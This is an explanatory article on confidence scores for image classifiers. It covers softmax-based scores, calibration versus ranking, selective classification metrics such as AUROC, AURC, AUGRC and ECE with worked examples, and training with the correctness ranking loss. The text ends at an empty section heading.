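# Training neural networks to know when they are wrong: correctness ranking losses and distance-based confidence scores

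## What a confidence score is and what it is used for

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to "cat" or "truck". A confidence score is a number that accompanies one of its predictions and helps a user decide whether to accept that prediction. A higher score means more trust in the prediction. Most image classifiers are now neural networks. Their accuracy is an average over many inputs, so a doctor cannot tell from it which scans the network has misread.

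If correct predictions tend to receive higher scores than errors, a hospital can send low-scoring scans to a specialist, and a self-driving car can rely on its other sensors when the camera network's score for an obstacle is low. Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, also use confidence scores to weight the votes of several classifiers and to recognise inputs that belong to none of the known classes.

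### From an image to a predicted class

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network of modest size, on CIFAR-10, a public collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph enters the network as a grid of 32 by 32 pixels. The layers before the output layer turn it into a vector of 512 numbers, called the embedding. Images of similar objects tend to have embeddings close together, and distance-based confidence scores depend on that.

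The output layer computes ten differently weighted sums of the 512 numbers, one per class, called logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

A function called softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. For class k with logit zₖ, the softmax probability is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all classes. Take a smaller network with three classes and the logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The exponential grows fast, and small changes in a logit therefore move the probabilities a good deal: adding 1 to the top logit lifts its probability from 0.70 to 0.86.

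Gogulapati's network classified 92.92% of 10,000 test images correctly and got the other 708 wrong. A confidence score is meant to identify such errors without access to the labels.

### Three scores read from the output

The simplest scores use nothing but the softmax probabilities. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, consider three of them:

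- The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the class probabilities, here 0.70.
- Entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. It is 0 when one class has all of it and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when three classes share it equally. More spread means less confidence, so the score is the negative of the entropy. Here that is −(0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23) = −0.80.
- The margin is the gap between the two most probable classes, here 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50.

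The three scores always rank predictions in the same order when there are two classes, but they can rank them differently when there are three or more, as a second output shows.

| Softmax output | MSP | Negative entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.60 | −0.72 | 0.21 |

MSP and margin rank the first output higher, while negative entropy ranks the second higher because that output gives the third class almost no probability. The choice may matter little in practice, since MSP and entropy separated errors from correct predictions almost equally well on Gogulapati's single network.

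All three scores need only one pass of the input through one network. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed an alternative, MC dropout, which switches off random units of the network and averages the outputs of many passes. Mandelbaum and Weinshall estimate that this typically takes a hundred times the usual computation per prediction. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed averaging the probabilities of several networks, five by default, that began training from different random weights.

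### Why training can leave a network highly confident in its errors

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. For classifiers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the labelled class. In the example above, the loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36 if the label is the first class and −ln 0.20 = 1.61 if it is the second.

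In principle, the cross-entropy loss favours accurate probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that it is a proper scoring rule, which means that its average over the true distribution of inputs and labels is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If a class is correct 70% of the time, predicting it with probability 0.99 gives a higher average loss than predicting it with 0.70, because the loss is much larger in the 30% of cases where the label is something else.

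But training uses a finite set of examples, and a large network can learn to classify nearly all of them correctly. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observe that the loss can still fall after this point if the network becomes more confident. Doubling the three logits in the example leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.91, which lowers the loss on a correctly classified image from 0.36 to 0.10. If the true class is the second one, the same doubling raises the loss from 1.61 to 2.62, but hardly any such images remain in the training set to offset the drop. When the network misclassifies new inputs, it therefore does so with high confidence.

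Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on those images got worse. They also found that overconfidence increased with larger networks and with weaker regularisation (constraints on the weights that limit how closely a network fits its training data), though they do not claim to have shown that either causes it.

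*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that the average MSP on wrong predictions was 0.80 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.86 for a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST. These numbers are badly misleading if read as probabilities of being right. But in the CIFAR-10 network, a randomly chosen correct prediction still had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen error 93% of the time, which is why MSP became the standard baseline.

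Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer image networks such as ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT tend to be underconfident on data like their training data. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images from the ImageNet collection, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.094 on average. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its average gap was smaller, at 0.038.

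### Calibration, ranking and unfamiliar inputs

People want at least three different things from a confidence score, and a score can provide one without the others.

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence scores match how often its predictions are correct. Of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, as an example from Moon and colleagues shows. If a two-class dataset is half positive and half negative, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated, because half of its predictions are correct. But since every prediction has the same score, the score can't be used to tell correct predictions from errors.

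Ranking concerns only the order in which a score places predictions. Suppose four predictions have the scores 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and only the first two are correct. The ranking is perfect because both correct predictions score above both errors, but the scores are badly calibrated, with an average of 0.975 and an accuracy of 50%. Improving one property does not necessarily improve the other. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that many calibration methods make the ranking worse.

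A third requirement is that the score be low on unfamiliar inputs. Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so a digit classifier has no output that means "not a digit". When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to theirs, the average MSP was 0.91. On images of printed letters it was 0.92, higher than the 0.86 that the same network averaged on the digits it misclassified. A threshold of 0.9 would reject a misclassified digit with the average score but accept a letter with the average score. The MSP was still somewhat useful, since a random digit scored higher than a random letter 85% of the time, but the letters were clearly harder to detect than the misclassified digits.

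Researchers disagree about how separate this third demand is. Moon and colleagues regard detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as fundamentally similar problems, because both depend on good ranking. Zhu and colleagues use "failure prediction" only for errors on inputs from the known classes, and "out-of-distribution detection" for inputs from classes the network never saw in training. The narrower usage is safer. A smudged 4 has a right answer that the network may miss, but a letter has no right answer among the ten digits, so success on smudged digits is no evidence of success on letters.

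### Accepting some predictions and abstaining on the rest

The most direct use of a confidence score is to decide which predictions to act on. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) adopts a definition in which a selective classifier combines a classifier with a confidence score and a threshold τ. If the score is at least τ, the system outputs the predicted class. Otherwise it abstains, and the input can go to a person or a slower model.

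Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. If the system accepts 800 images out of 1,000 and gets 16 of the 800 wrong, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2%. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, and it also reduces selective risk if the score tends to rank correct predictions above wrong ones.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, tried this with MSP on a CIFAR-10 network that was about 93.5% accurate. With a strict threshold, the network answered on 78.6% of test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a looser threshold, it answered on 96% and was wrong on 4.9% of those. They add that for this purpose a score only needs to rank predictions, not be a probability. For instance, if every score were squared, a threshold of 0.81 would accept the same predictions that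 0.9 did before.

Calibration is still useful here because it lets the user calculate the threshold from costs. Suppose a human check costs $1 and an accepted error costs $10. Accepting a prediction that is right with probability p costs $10 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than the cost of a check only when p is above 0.9. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, applies the same reasoning to using rain forecasts to decide whether to take an umbrella, and proves that when the forecasts are calibrated at every value, this threshold does at least as well as any other. If a score ranks well but is not calibrated, the user has to find the threshold by trying values on labelled examples.

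### What confidence in a single prediction can mean

A single prediction is either right or wrong, so its outcome can't show whether 0.6 or 0.9 was the better score. Höltgen explains that the difference appears only over many predictions. About 60 of 100 events forecast at 0.6 should occur, and about 90 of 100 forecast at 0.9. We can therefore use calibrated forecasts to predict how many events will occur, but not which ones. Statistical guarantees for selective classifiers have the same limit. Gogulapati stresses that a certified error rate of 5% applies to a population of accepted images, not to any particular image.

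A probability for one case therefore describes a group of similar cases, but it is hard to decide which cases count as similar. According to *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), we can use data to measure averages within sufficiently large groups but never the probability of an individual outcome, and every individual belongs to many groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, suppose a network labels a dark photograph "cat" with an MSP of 0.9. The photograph belongs to the group of all predictions at 0.9, of which perhaps 90% are correct, and also to the group of dark photographs labelled "cat", of which perhaps only 70% are correct. The network can be perfectly calibrated on the first group while it is overconfident on the second.

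The narrowest group would consist of all inputs identical to the one in question. Rabanser and Papernot define the ideal ranking as one that orders inputs by the probability that the prediction is correct given the input. Even that ranking does not always put every correct prediction above every error. If two people write the same ambiguous stroke, one meaning a 4 and the other a 9, the network receives the same image twice and gives the same answer with the same score, but the answer is correct for only one of them.

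Natural images almost never repeat exactly, so nobody can count this frequency directly. A method has to use a countable substitute, such as how often the network classified a training example correctly during training, or how many of an input's nearest training examples have the predicted label.

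## Measuring whether a score separates correct predictions from errors

An example with ten predictions shows how the common measures work and where they disagree. Suppose a classifier gets eight of the ten right, and two confidence scores each rank all ten from 1 (most confident) to 10 (least confident). Score 1 places the two errors at ranks 3 and 9, and score 2 places them at ranks 5 and 7. A perfect score would place them at ranks 9 and 10.

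### Counting misordered pairs

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores above a randomly chosen error. To compute it, pair every correct prediction with every error and count the pairs in which the error has the higher score:

AUROC = 1 − (misordered pairs) / (correct predictions × errors),

where a tie counts as half a misordered pair. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random one averages 0.5.

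The example has 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. Under score 1, the error at rank 3 ranks above six correct predictions and the error at rank 9 ranks above one, which makes 7 misordered pairs. Under score 2, the error at rank 5 ranks above four correct predictions and the error at rank 7 ranks above three, which also makes 7. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1 − 7/16 = 0.5625, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

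The abbreviation stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". As the threshold falls and the system accepts more predictions, this curve plots the true positive rate (the share of correct predictions it accepts) against the false positive rate (the share of errors it accepts). The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is a single point on the curve:

FPR95 = (errors scoring at least τ) / (all errors),

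where τ is the highest threshold that still accepts at least 95% of the correct predictions. In the example, 95% of eight is 7.6, so the threshold must accept all eight. The last correct prediction is at rank 10 under both scores, so the system accepts both errors as well and FPR95 is 100%. For the perfect score it is 0%. If seven of the eight were enough, the rate would be 50% for score 1 and 100% for score 2, so a few correct predictions with low scores can decide the result.

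Papers also differ in what they call a positive. Gogulapati treats errors as the positives. AUROC stays the same under this convention, but FPR95 becomes the share of correct predictions that the system rejects to catch 95% of the errors. This FPR95 is 75% for score 1 and 50% for score 2.

*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) warns that a high AUROC can look better than it is when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 predictions are errors and the AUROC is 0.95. On average, about 50 of the 990 correct predictions score below each error, so a person who reviews the least confident predictions first will mostly find correct ones. Average precision describes this better. For each error, it takes the share of errors among all predictions from the bottom of the ranking up to and including that one, then averages these shares. Score 1 gets (1/2 + 2/8)/2 = 0.375 and score 2 gets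 (1/4 + 2/6)/2 ≈ 0.29. Score 1 is better by this measure because one of its errors is near the bottom.

### The error rate at each coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk for every possible coverage. Sort the predictions by confidence and let eᵢ be 1 if the prediction at rank i is an error and 0 otherwise. The selective risk after accepting the top k predictions is

Rₖ = (e₁ + … + eₖ) / k.

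| Accepted (k) | Score 1 | Score 2 | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

AURC, the area under this curve, is the average of the n selective risks:

AURC = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n.

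The columns add up to about 1.640, 1.325 and 0.311, so AURC is about 0.164 for score 1, 0.132 for score 2 and 0.031 for the perfect ordering. Even the perfect ordering has an AURC above zero, because at full coverage the system accepts the errors too.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, therefore subtract the AURC of the perfect ordering, AURC*, and call the result excess AURC:

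E-AURC = AURC − AURC*.

This gives 0.133 for score 1 and 0.101 for score 2. Geifman and colleagues give an approximation for the AURC of a perfect ranking, AURC* ≈ r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the error rate at full coverage. The approximation is accurate on their CIFAR-100 test set of 10,000 images, where it gives 0.04800 and the exact value is 0.04802. It is poor for ten predictions, where it gives 0.0215 instead of 0.031.

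The two curves in the table cross. At 40% coverage, score 1 has a selective risk of 25% and score 2 has a risk of 0%, but at 80% coverage, score 1 has a risk of 12.5% and score 2 has a risk of 25%. A user who wants to accept 80% of predictions should choose score 1 despite its higher AURC. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that no single area can capture such a reversal.

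A network with a better AURC can still be the worse choice when a task requires a fixed accuracy. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 ImageNet classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. But with MSP as the score, it could not exceed 95% accuracy on its accepted predictions at any coverage, whereas ViT-B/32-SAM did so at every coverage below 50%. For tasks with a fixed accuracy requirement, Galil and colleagues recommend reporting the largest coverage that meets it.

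### Counting errors against all predictions

Selective risk divides the accepted errors by the number of accepted predictions. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, divide them by the number of all predictions, including those the system rejects. They call the result the generalised risk:

Gₖ = (e₁ + … + eₖ) / n.

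AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage. For score 1, the curve is 0 up to 20% coverage, 0.1 from 30% to 80%, and 0.2 from 90%. For score 2, it is 0 up to 40%, 0.1 at 50% and 60%, and 0.2 from 70%. Each score's ten values add up to 1.0, which gives 0.10 when multiplied by the step of 0.1. Joining the points with straight lines counts only half of the last value, which subtracts 0.01, so AUGRC is 0.09 for both scores.

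It is no accident that two scores with equal AUROC also have equal AUGRC. Traub and colleagues derived the relation

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2,

where acc is the accuracy at full coverage. A short argument shows why. Averaging over coverage is like picking one prediction at random and using its score as the threshold. AUGRC is then the probability that a second random prediction is an error and scores above the first. There are two ways for this to happen:

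- The first prediction is correct, the second is an error, and the pair is misordered. The probability of this is acc × (1 − acc) × (1 − AUROC).
- Both predictions are errors, which has probability (1 − acc)². By symmetry, the second scores above the first half of the time.

In the example, there are 100 ways to draw two predictions if the same one may come up twice. Seven of these are misordered pairs. Another four consist of two errors, and half of them count, so the total is 9/100, which matches the area. The formula gives the same result, 0.4375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2²/2 = 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.09. A perfect score would have an AUGRC of 0.02, and a random one would average 0.10.

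When several scores rank the predictions of one classifier, accuracy is fixed and AUGRC puts the scores in the same order as AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on rare-disease diagnosis, confirms this relation on real runs to within 0.00001. It concludes that AUGRC can't serve as an independent check on a result obtained with AUROC.

### How much a confident error should count

Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to high-confidence errors. Suppose n predictions are ranked from most to least confident and the top k are accepted. An error at rank t adds 1/k to the selective risk for every k from t to n, so its total contribution to AURC is (1/t + … + 1/n)/n. Its contribution to AUGRC is (n − t + ½)/n², which falls by the same amount with each rank.

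| Rank of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2929 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.1429 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.0846 | 0.055 |
| 7 | 0.0479 | 0.035 |
| 9 | 0.0211 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.005 |

Going from score 1 to score 2 moves one error down from rank 3 to rank 5 and the other up from rank 9 to rank 7. These moves change AUGRC by 0.02 each in opposite directions, so they cancel out. The first move lowers AURC by 0.058 and the second raises it by only 0.027, so score 2 has the better (lower) AURC.

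The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that AURC is an error rate in which each error has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions that score no higher than it does. The average weight is 1, but an error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69 and one at the edge of the top 1% has a weight of 4.6. In a test set of 10,000, an error on the highest-scoring prediction has about 9.8 times the average weight. In AUGRC, its weight is at most twice the average.

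AURC can therefore get worse when both the classifier and the ranking get better. Traub and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 when they compared MC dropout with Deep Gamblers, a method that trains the network to output a score for abstaining. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC but a worse AURC, because four of its 446 errors came early in the ranking and raised the selective risk at low coverage. Many of the most confident errors of both methods were ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the labels. In their wider comparison of 13 scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the best three on five of six datasets.

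*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022), by some of the same researchers, had recommended AURC because it was the existing metric that reflected both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking in a single number. AUGRC also combines the two, but in a way that is easier to interpret.

AURC averages the error rate among accepted predictions, with equal weight on every coverage. This can still suit some users, such as a laboratory that promises its clients a low error rate on the results it releases automatically and may release only the most confident ones. If it released the top three of the ten predictions, one would be wrong under score 1 and none under score 2, even though the two scores have equal AUGRC. AUGRC suits a hospital that counts how many errors get through out of all the scans it processes. If the likely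 range of coverage is known, computing either area over just that range is more informative than computing both over the full range.

### Comparing classifiers with different errors

AURC depends heavily on accuracy. Galil and colleagues give an example with two hypothetical models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is 95% accurate and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is 40% accurate, but it gives its correct predictions a confidence of 0.6 and its errors 0.4, so an investor who acts only on the 0.6 predictions never loses. Model A's confidence contains no information about which predictions are wrong, yet model A has the better AURC, 0.05 against about 0.23. AUROC is 0.5 for model A and 1 for model B.

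E-AURC removes only part of this dependence. For a score that ranks at random, the expected AURC is simply the error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes. Its E-AURC is therefore about 0.18 for a large test set with 20% errors but 0.05 for one with 5% errors, although the two rankings are equally useless. Cattelan and Silva correct for this by dividing E-AURC by the gap between the random and the perfect value:

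normalised AURC = (AURC − AURC*) / (r − AURC*).

This measure is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 1 for a random one. In the example, it is 0.79 for score 1 and 0.60 for score 2. It still gives extra weight to confident errors.

AUROC has the opposite problem, since it ignores accuracy. Suppose the classifier under score 1 also gets the prediction at rank 10 wrong. The errors are now at ranks 3, 9 and 10, and only 5 of 21 pairs are misordered. AUROC rises from 0.56 to 0.76, although the system is no better at any coverage and worse at full coverage. AURC and AUGRC both correctly get worse, rising from 0.164 to 0.174 and from 0.090 to 0.095, respectively.

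Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, did the same with a real CIFAR-10 network. They relabelled the 300 least confident correct predictions as errors, which lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 92.3%. AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981, while AURC worsened by 38%. They concluded that AUROC compares scores fairly only on the same classifier.

Galil and colleagues disagree, arguing that the score in this experiment does separate the altered classifier's errors better, so AUROC should rise. They also looked for a general bias toward inaccurate models. In an earlier version of their study, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), the correlation between AUROC and accuracy over 484 models was only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. This is good evidence against a general bias, but it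 does not rule out a misleading result in a particular comparison. Jaeger and colleagues explain that a method that changes how the network trains also changes which predictions are errors, so its score is tested on a different set of errors. The method may get a higher AUROC simply by adding errors that are easy to detect. Comparisons of networks trained with different losses therefore need to report accuracy alongside AUROC, or use a combined measure such as AUGRC instead.

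### Expected calibration error

All the measures so far depend only on the order of the scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on their values. It sorts predictions into m bins by confidence, usually 10 or 15 of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) × |accⱼ − confⱼ|,

where bin j contains nⱼ predictions with accuracy accⱼ and mean confidence confⱼ.

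Suppose the ten predictions have confidences 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89, 0.87, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.81. With ten bins, the first five fall between 0.9 and 1, with a mean of 0.95, and the other five fall between 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.85. Under both scores each bin contains one error, so accuracy is 0.8 in each and ECE is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.10. The perfect ordering has both errors in the lower bin, so accuracy is 1 in the upper bin and 0.6 in the lower. Its ECE is ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.15, which makes it the worst calibrated of the three even though it ranks the predictions best.

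Bins can also hide large errors. In the network that Ding and colleagues studied, the gap for predictions with confidence between 0.9 and 1 was only 0.0215, but predictions between 0.90 and 0.91 were right only half the time. Most predictions in the bin had confidence above 0.98 and were nearly always right, so they dominated the average. Ding and colleagues recommend bins that adapt to where the predictions lie.

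### What a finite test set does to the estimates

The precision of AUROC depends mostly on the number of errors, which is small for an accurate classifier. If a score ranks eight correct predictions and two errors at random, the standard deviation of its AUROC is 0.24, so the 0.5625 in the example is no evidence that the score separates correct predictions from errors. With 9,500 correct predictions and 500 errors, the standard deviation falls to 0.013.

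AURC is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on the few most confident predictions. Zhou and colleagues calculated that, with 1,000 predictions, the weights in a sample typically differ from their true values by about 0.03 in the middle of the ranking and about 1.3 for the most confident prediction. The AURC estimate is slightly biased but approaches the true value as the number of test predictions, n, grows, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n). Going from 100 to 10,000 predictions reduces this bound about sevenfold, compared with tenfold for an ordinary average. SELE, a simpler substitute that other researchers had proposed as a lower bound on AURC, stayed too low even with large samples.

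Software adds differences of its own, especially in small test sets:

- **Ties.** Jaeger and colleagues found published code that accepts tied predictions one at a time in arbitrary order. If all ten predictions in the example had the same score, AURC could come out anywhere from 0.031 to 0.486, depending on how the file happened to list them. Gogulapati averages over all orders within a tie, which gives 0.20.
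- **Integration.** *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the risk-coverage curve with straight lines and divides by the width of the range from 1/n to 1. This would change the example's AURC values from 0.164 and 0.132 to 0.171 and 0.136. For AUGRC, Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, shows that adding up the values without straight lines raises the result by r/(2n), which is the 0.01 removed earlier. This can reverse a close comparison between classifiers with different error rates.
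- **Pooling.** The Pap smear study trained five networks on different parts of its data. It warns that one AURC for all their test predictions together can differ appreciably from the average of five separate values, because the same confidence may mean different things in different networks.

The bootstrap is a common way to check how much a comparison depends on the particular test set. Traub and colleagues sampled with replacement from the original test set to create 500 new ones of the same size, then ranked the methods on each. A method that leads on nearly all of them is probably better on similar data, while one that leads on just over half may do so only because of a few images.

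Comparing scores with similar AUGRC also requires many labels. When two scores rank the same classifier's predictions, we know without any labels that accuracy is equal, but AUGRC depends on where the errors fall in each ranking. Using pretrained image classifiers and 10,000 test images, Kuboyama needed 68% to 91% of the labels to be certain which score had the lowest AUGRC. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the lowest still required 50% to 67% of the labels.

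## Training a classifier with the correctness ranking loss

Cross-entropy is computed on each training example separately, so it does not directly penalize a network for being more confident in its errors than in its correct predictions. Moon and colleagues add such a penalty with the correctness ranking loss (CRL), which compares training examples in pairs. The loss is positive unless the network is sufficiently more confident on the example it has classified correctly more often. The architecture stays the same, and after training the user still reads the confidence score from the softmax output.

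The ideal ranking orders inputs by the network's probability of classifying each one correctly, which nobody can observe. Training goes through the whole training set many times, and the network classifies every example once in each pass, or epoch. An example's correctness frequency, c, is the share of these classifications that were correct. Moon and colleagues assume that c is roughly proportional to the probability of being correct, and use it in place of that probability.

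### The procedure

Networks train on small random groups of examples, called mini-batches, and adjust their weights after each one. With CRL, every step goes as follows:

1. Compute the softmax probabilities for the mini-batch.
2. Check whether each predicted class matches its label, and update the example's correctness frequency c. This adds almost no computation, because training needs the probabilities anyway.
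3. Compute the confidence κ of each example, for instance its MSP.
4. Pair each example with the next one in the mini-batch, and the last with the first.
5. For each pair, compute

   CRL(i, j) = max(0, −g(cᵢ, cⱼ)(κᵢ − κⱼ) + |cᵢ − cⱼ|),

   where g is 1 if cᵢ > cⱼ, −1 if cᵢ < cⱼ and 0 if they are equal.
6. Add up the pair losses, multiply the sum by a constant λ, add the result to the cross-entropy loss, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

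A mini-batch of 128 examples contains 8,128 pairs, and step 4 uses only 128 of them to save computation. The mini-batches change from epoch to epoch, so each example is paired with different examples during training. Moon and colleagues set λ to 1 and did not tune it. They also tried the margin and the negative entropy as κ. Entropy has a different range from c, so they first rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1.

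### A worked pair

Suppose the network has classified one example correctly in 90% of epochs and another in 40%, and its current confidences are 0.95 and 0.85. The first example has the higher frequency, so g is 1 and the loss is max(0, −0.10 + 0.50) = 0.40. The loss is positive even though the confidences are in the right order, because they differ by only 0.10 while the frequencies differ by 0.50.

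| Frequencies | Confidences | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.85 and 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.95 and 0.45 | 0 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.99 and 0.60 | 0 |

Raising the first confidence by 0.01 reduces the loss by 0.01, and so does lowering the second by 0.01. Training therefore pushes the first up and the second down with equal force. The first can rise by only 0.05, so most of the change has to come from lowering the second.

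In the last row, the frequencies are equal, so g, |cᵢ − cⱼ| and the loss are all 0, whatever the confidences are. The loss therefore doesn't train the network to rank two examples that it always classifies correctly. Such pairs are common, because modern networks classify most training examples correctly for most of training. The training signal comes from pairs in which at least one example has been misclassified, and it weakens as training goes on. An example that the network gets wrong in the first 20 epochs and right afterward has a frequency of 0.80 after 100 epochs but 0.93 after 300. The required gap in confidence between it and an example that was always right shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07.

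CRL can work against cross-entropy. When the network classifies an example correctly and gives the correct class probability p, cross-entropy raises p with a gradient of size 1/p, which is 1.18 at p = 0.85. Each pair in which this example has the lower frequency and the confidence gap is too small lowers p with a gradient of size λ. Every example belongs to two pairs. With λ = 1, one such pair only slows the rise in confidence, but two together outweigh cross-entropy whenever p is above 0.5. CRL can therefore keep the network from becoming almost certain about examples it has often misclassified.

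When κ is the MSP, CRL can raise the network's confidence in a wrong class, because the MSP is the probability of whichever class the network currently predicts. This happens if the network misclassifies the example with frequency 0.9 in this epoch, and only cross-entropy then counteracts the increase.

### Training history as a substitute for the chance of being right

Part of the evidence for using c comes from *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018). They counted forgetting events, in which a network gets an example right at one presentation and wrong at the next. Forgetting events are related to correctness frequency, but two examples with the same frequency can have different numbers of them. An example with the record wrong, wrong, right, right, right has a frequency of 0.6 and no forgetting events, while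 one with the record right, wrong, right, wrong, right has the same frequency and two forgetting events.

On CIFAR-10, 31.3% of the training images were learned and never forgotten in any of five training runs. These tended to show obvious, centred objects, such as a plane against a clear sky, while the most forgotten images were ambiguous or unusual. Forgetting counts were consistent between runs with different random seeds, with an average correlation of 0.89. When Toneva and colleagues shuffled the weight updates to see how much forgetting happens by chance, no example was forgotten more than twice.

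A count can be repeatable without predicting how a network does on images it has never seen. In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether training statistics predict this. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 10% to 90% of the training set, and recorded how often the networks that had not seen an image classified it correctly. They then compared these rates with statistics for the same images from ordinary training on the full set. For the probability of the labelled class, averaged over the epochs so far, the rank correlation with these rates peaked at about 0.9. The correctness frequency, which is the fraction of epochs so far in which the network classified the image correctly, also correlated strongly. The number of forgetting events correlated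 slightly less well and took longer to become informative, since a network can't forget an example before learning it.

This is good evidence that c puts examples in roughly the right order, but its values are less trustworthy because networks memorise. If a network learns the label of a very unusual image halfway through training and keeps it, the image ends with a correctness frequency of 0.5. Jiang and colleagues found that networks that had not trained on the hardest images sometimes did worse than chance on them. Correctness frequency can therefore be much higher than the chance of being right on hard inputs, and the gaps that CRL requires depend on these values.

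Moon and colleagues note in a footnote that c is not, strictly speaking, an appropriate estimator of a probability, because the examinations are not independent. The same network is examined each time, and it trains on the correct label between examinations. If 300 examinations were independent, a frequency of 0.9 would have a standard error of 0.017, but that calculation does not apply here.

The frequencies also depend on the method used to adjust the network's weights. Jiang and colleagues compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method and the one used in the original CRL experiments, with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. With SGD, the network barely improved on the hardest examples while the steps were large, whereas with Adam it learned easy and hard examples at more similar speeds. CRL may therefore get a weaker signal from training with Adam.

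### Wrong labels and rare examples

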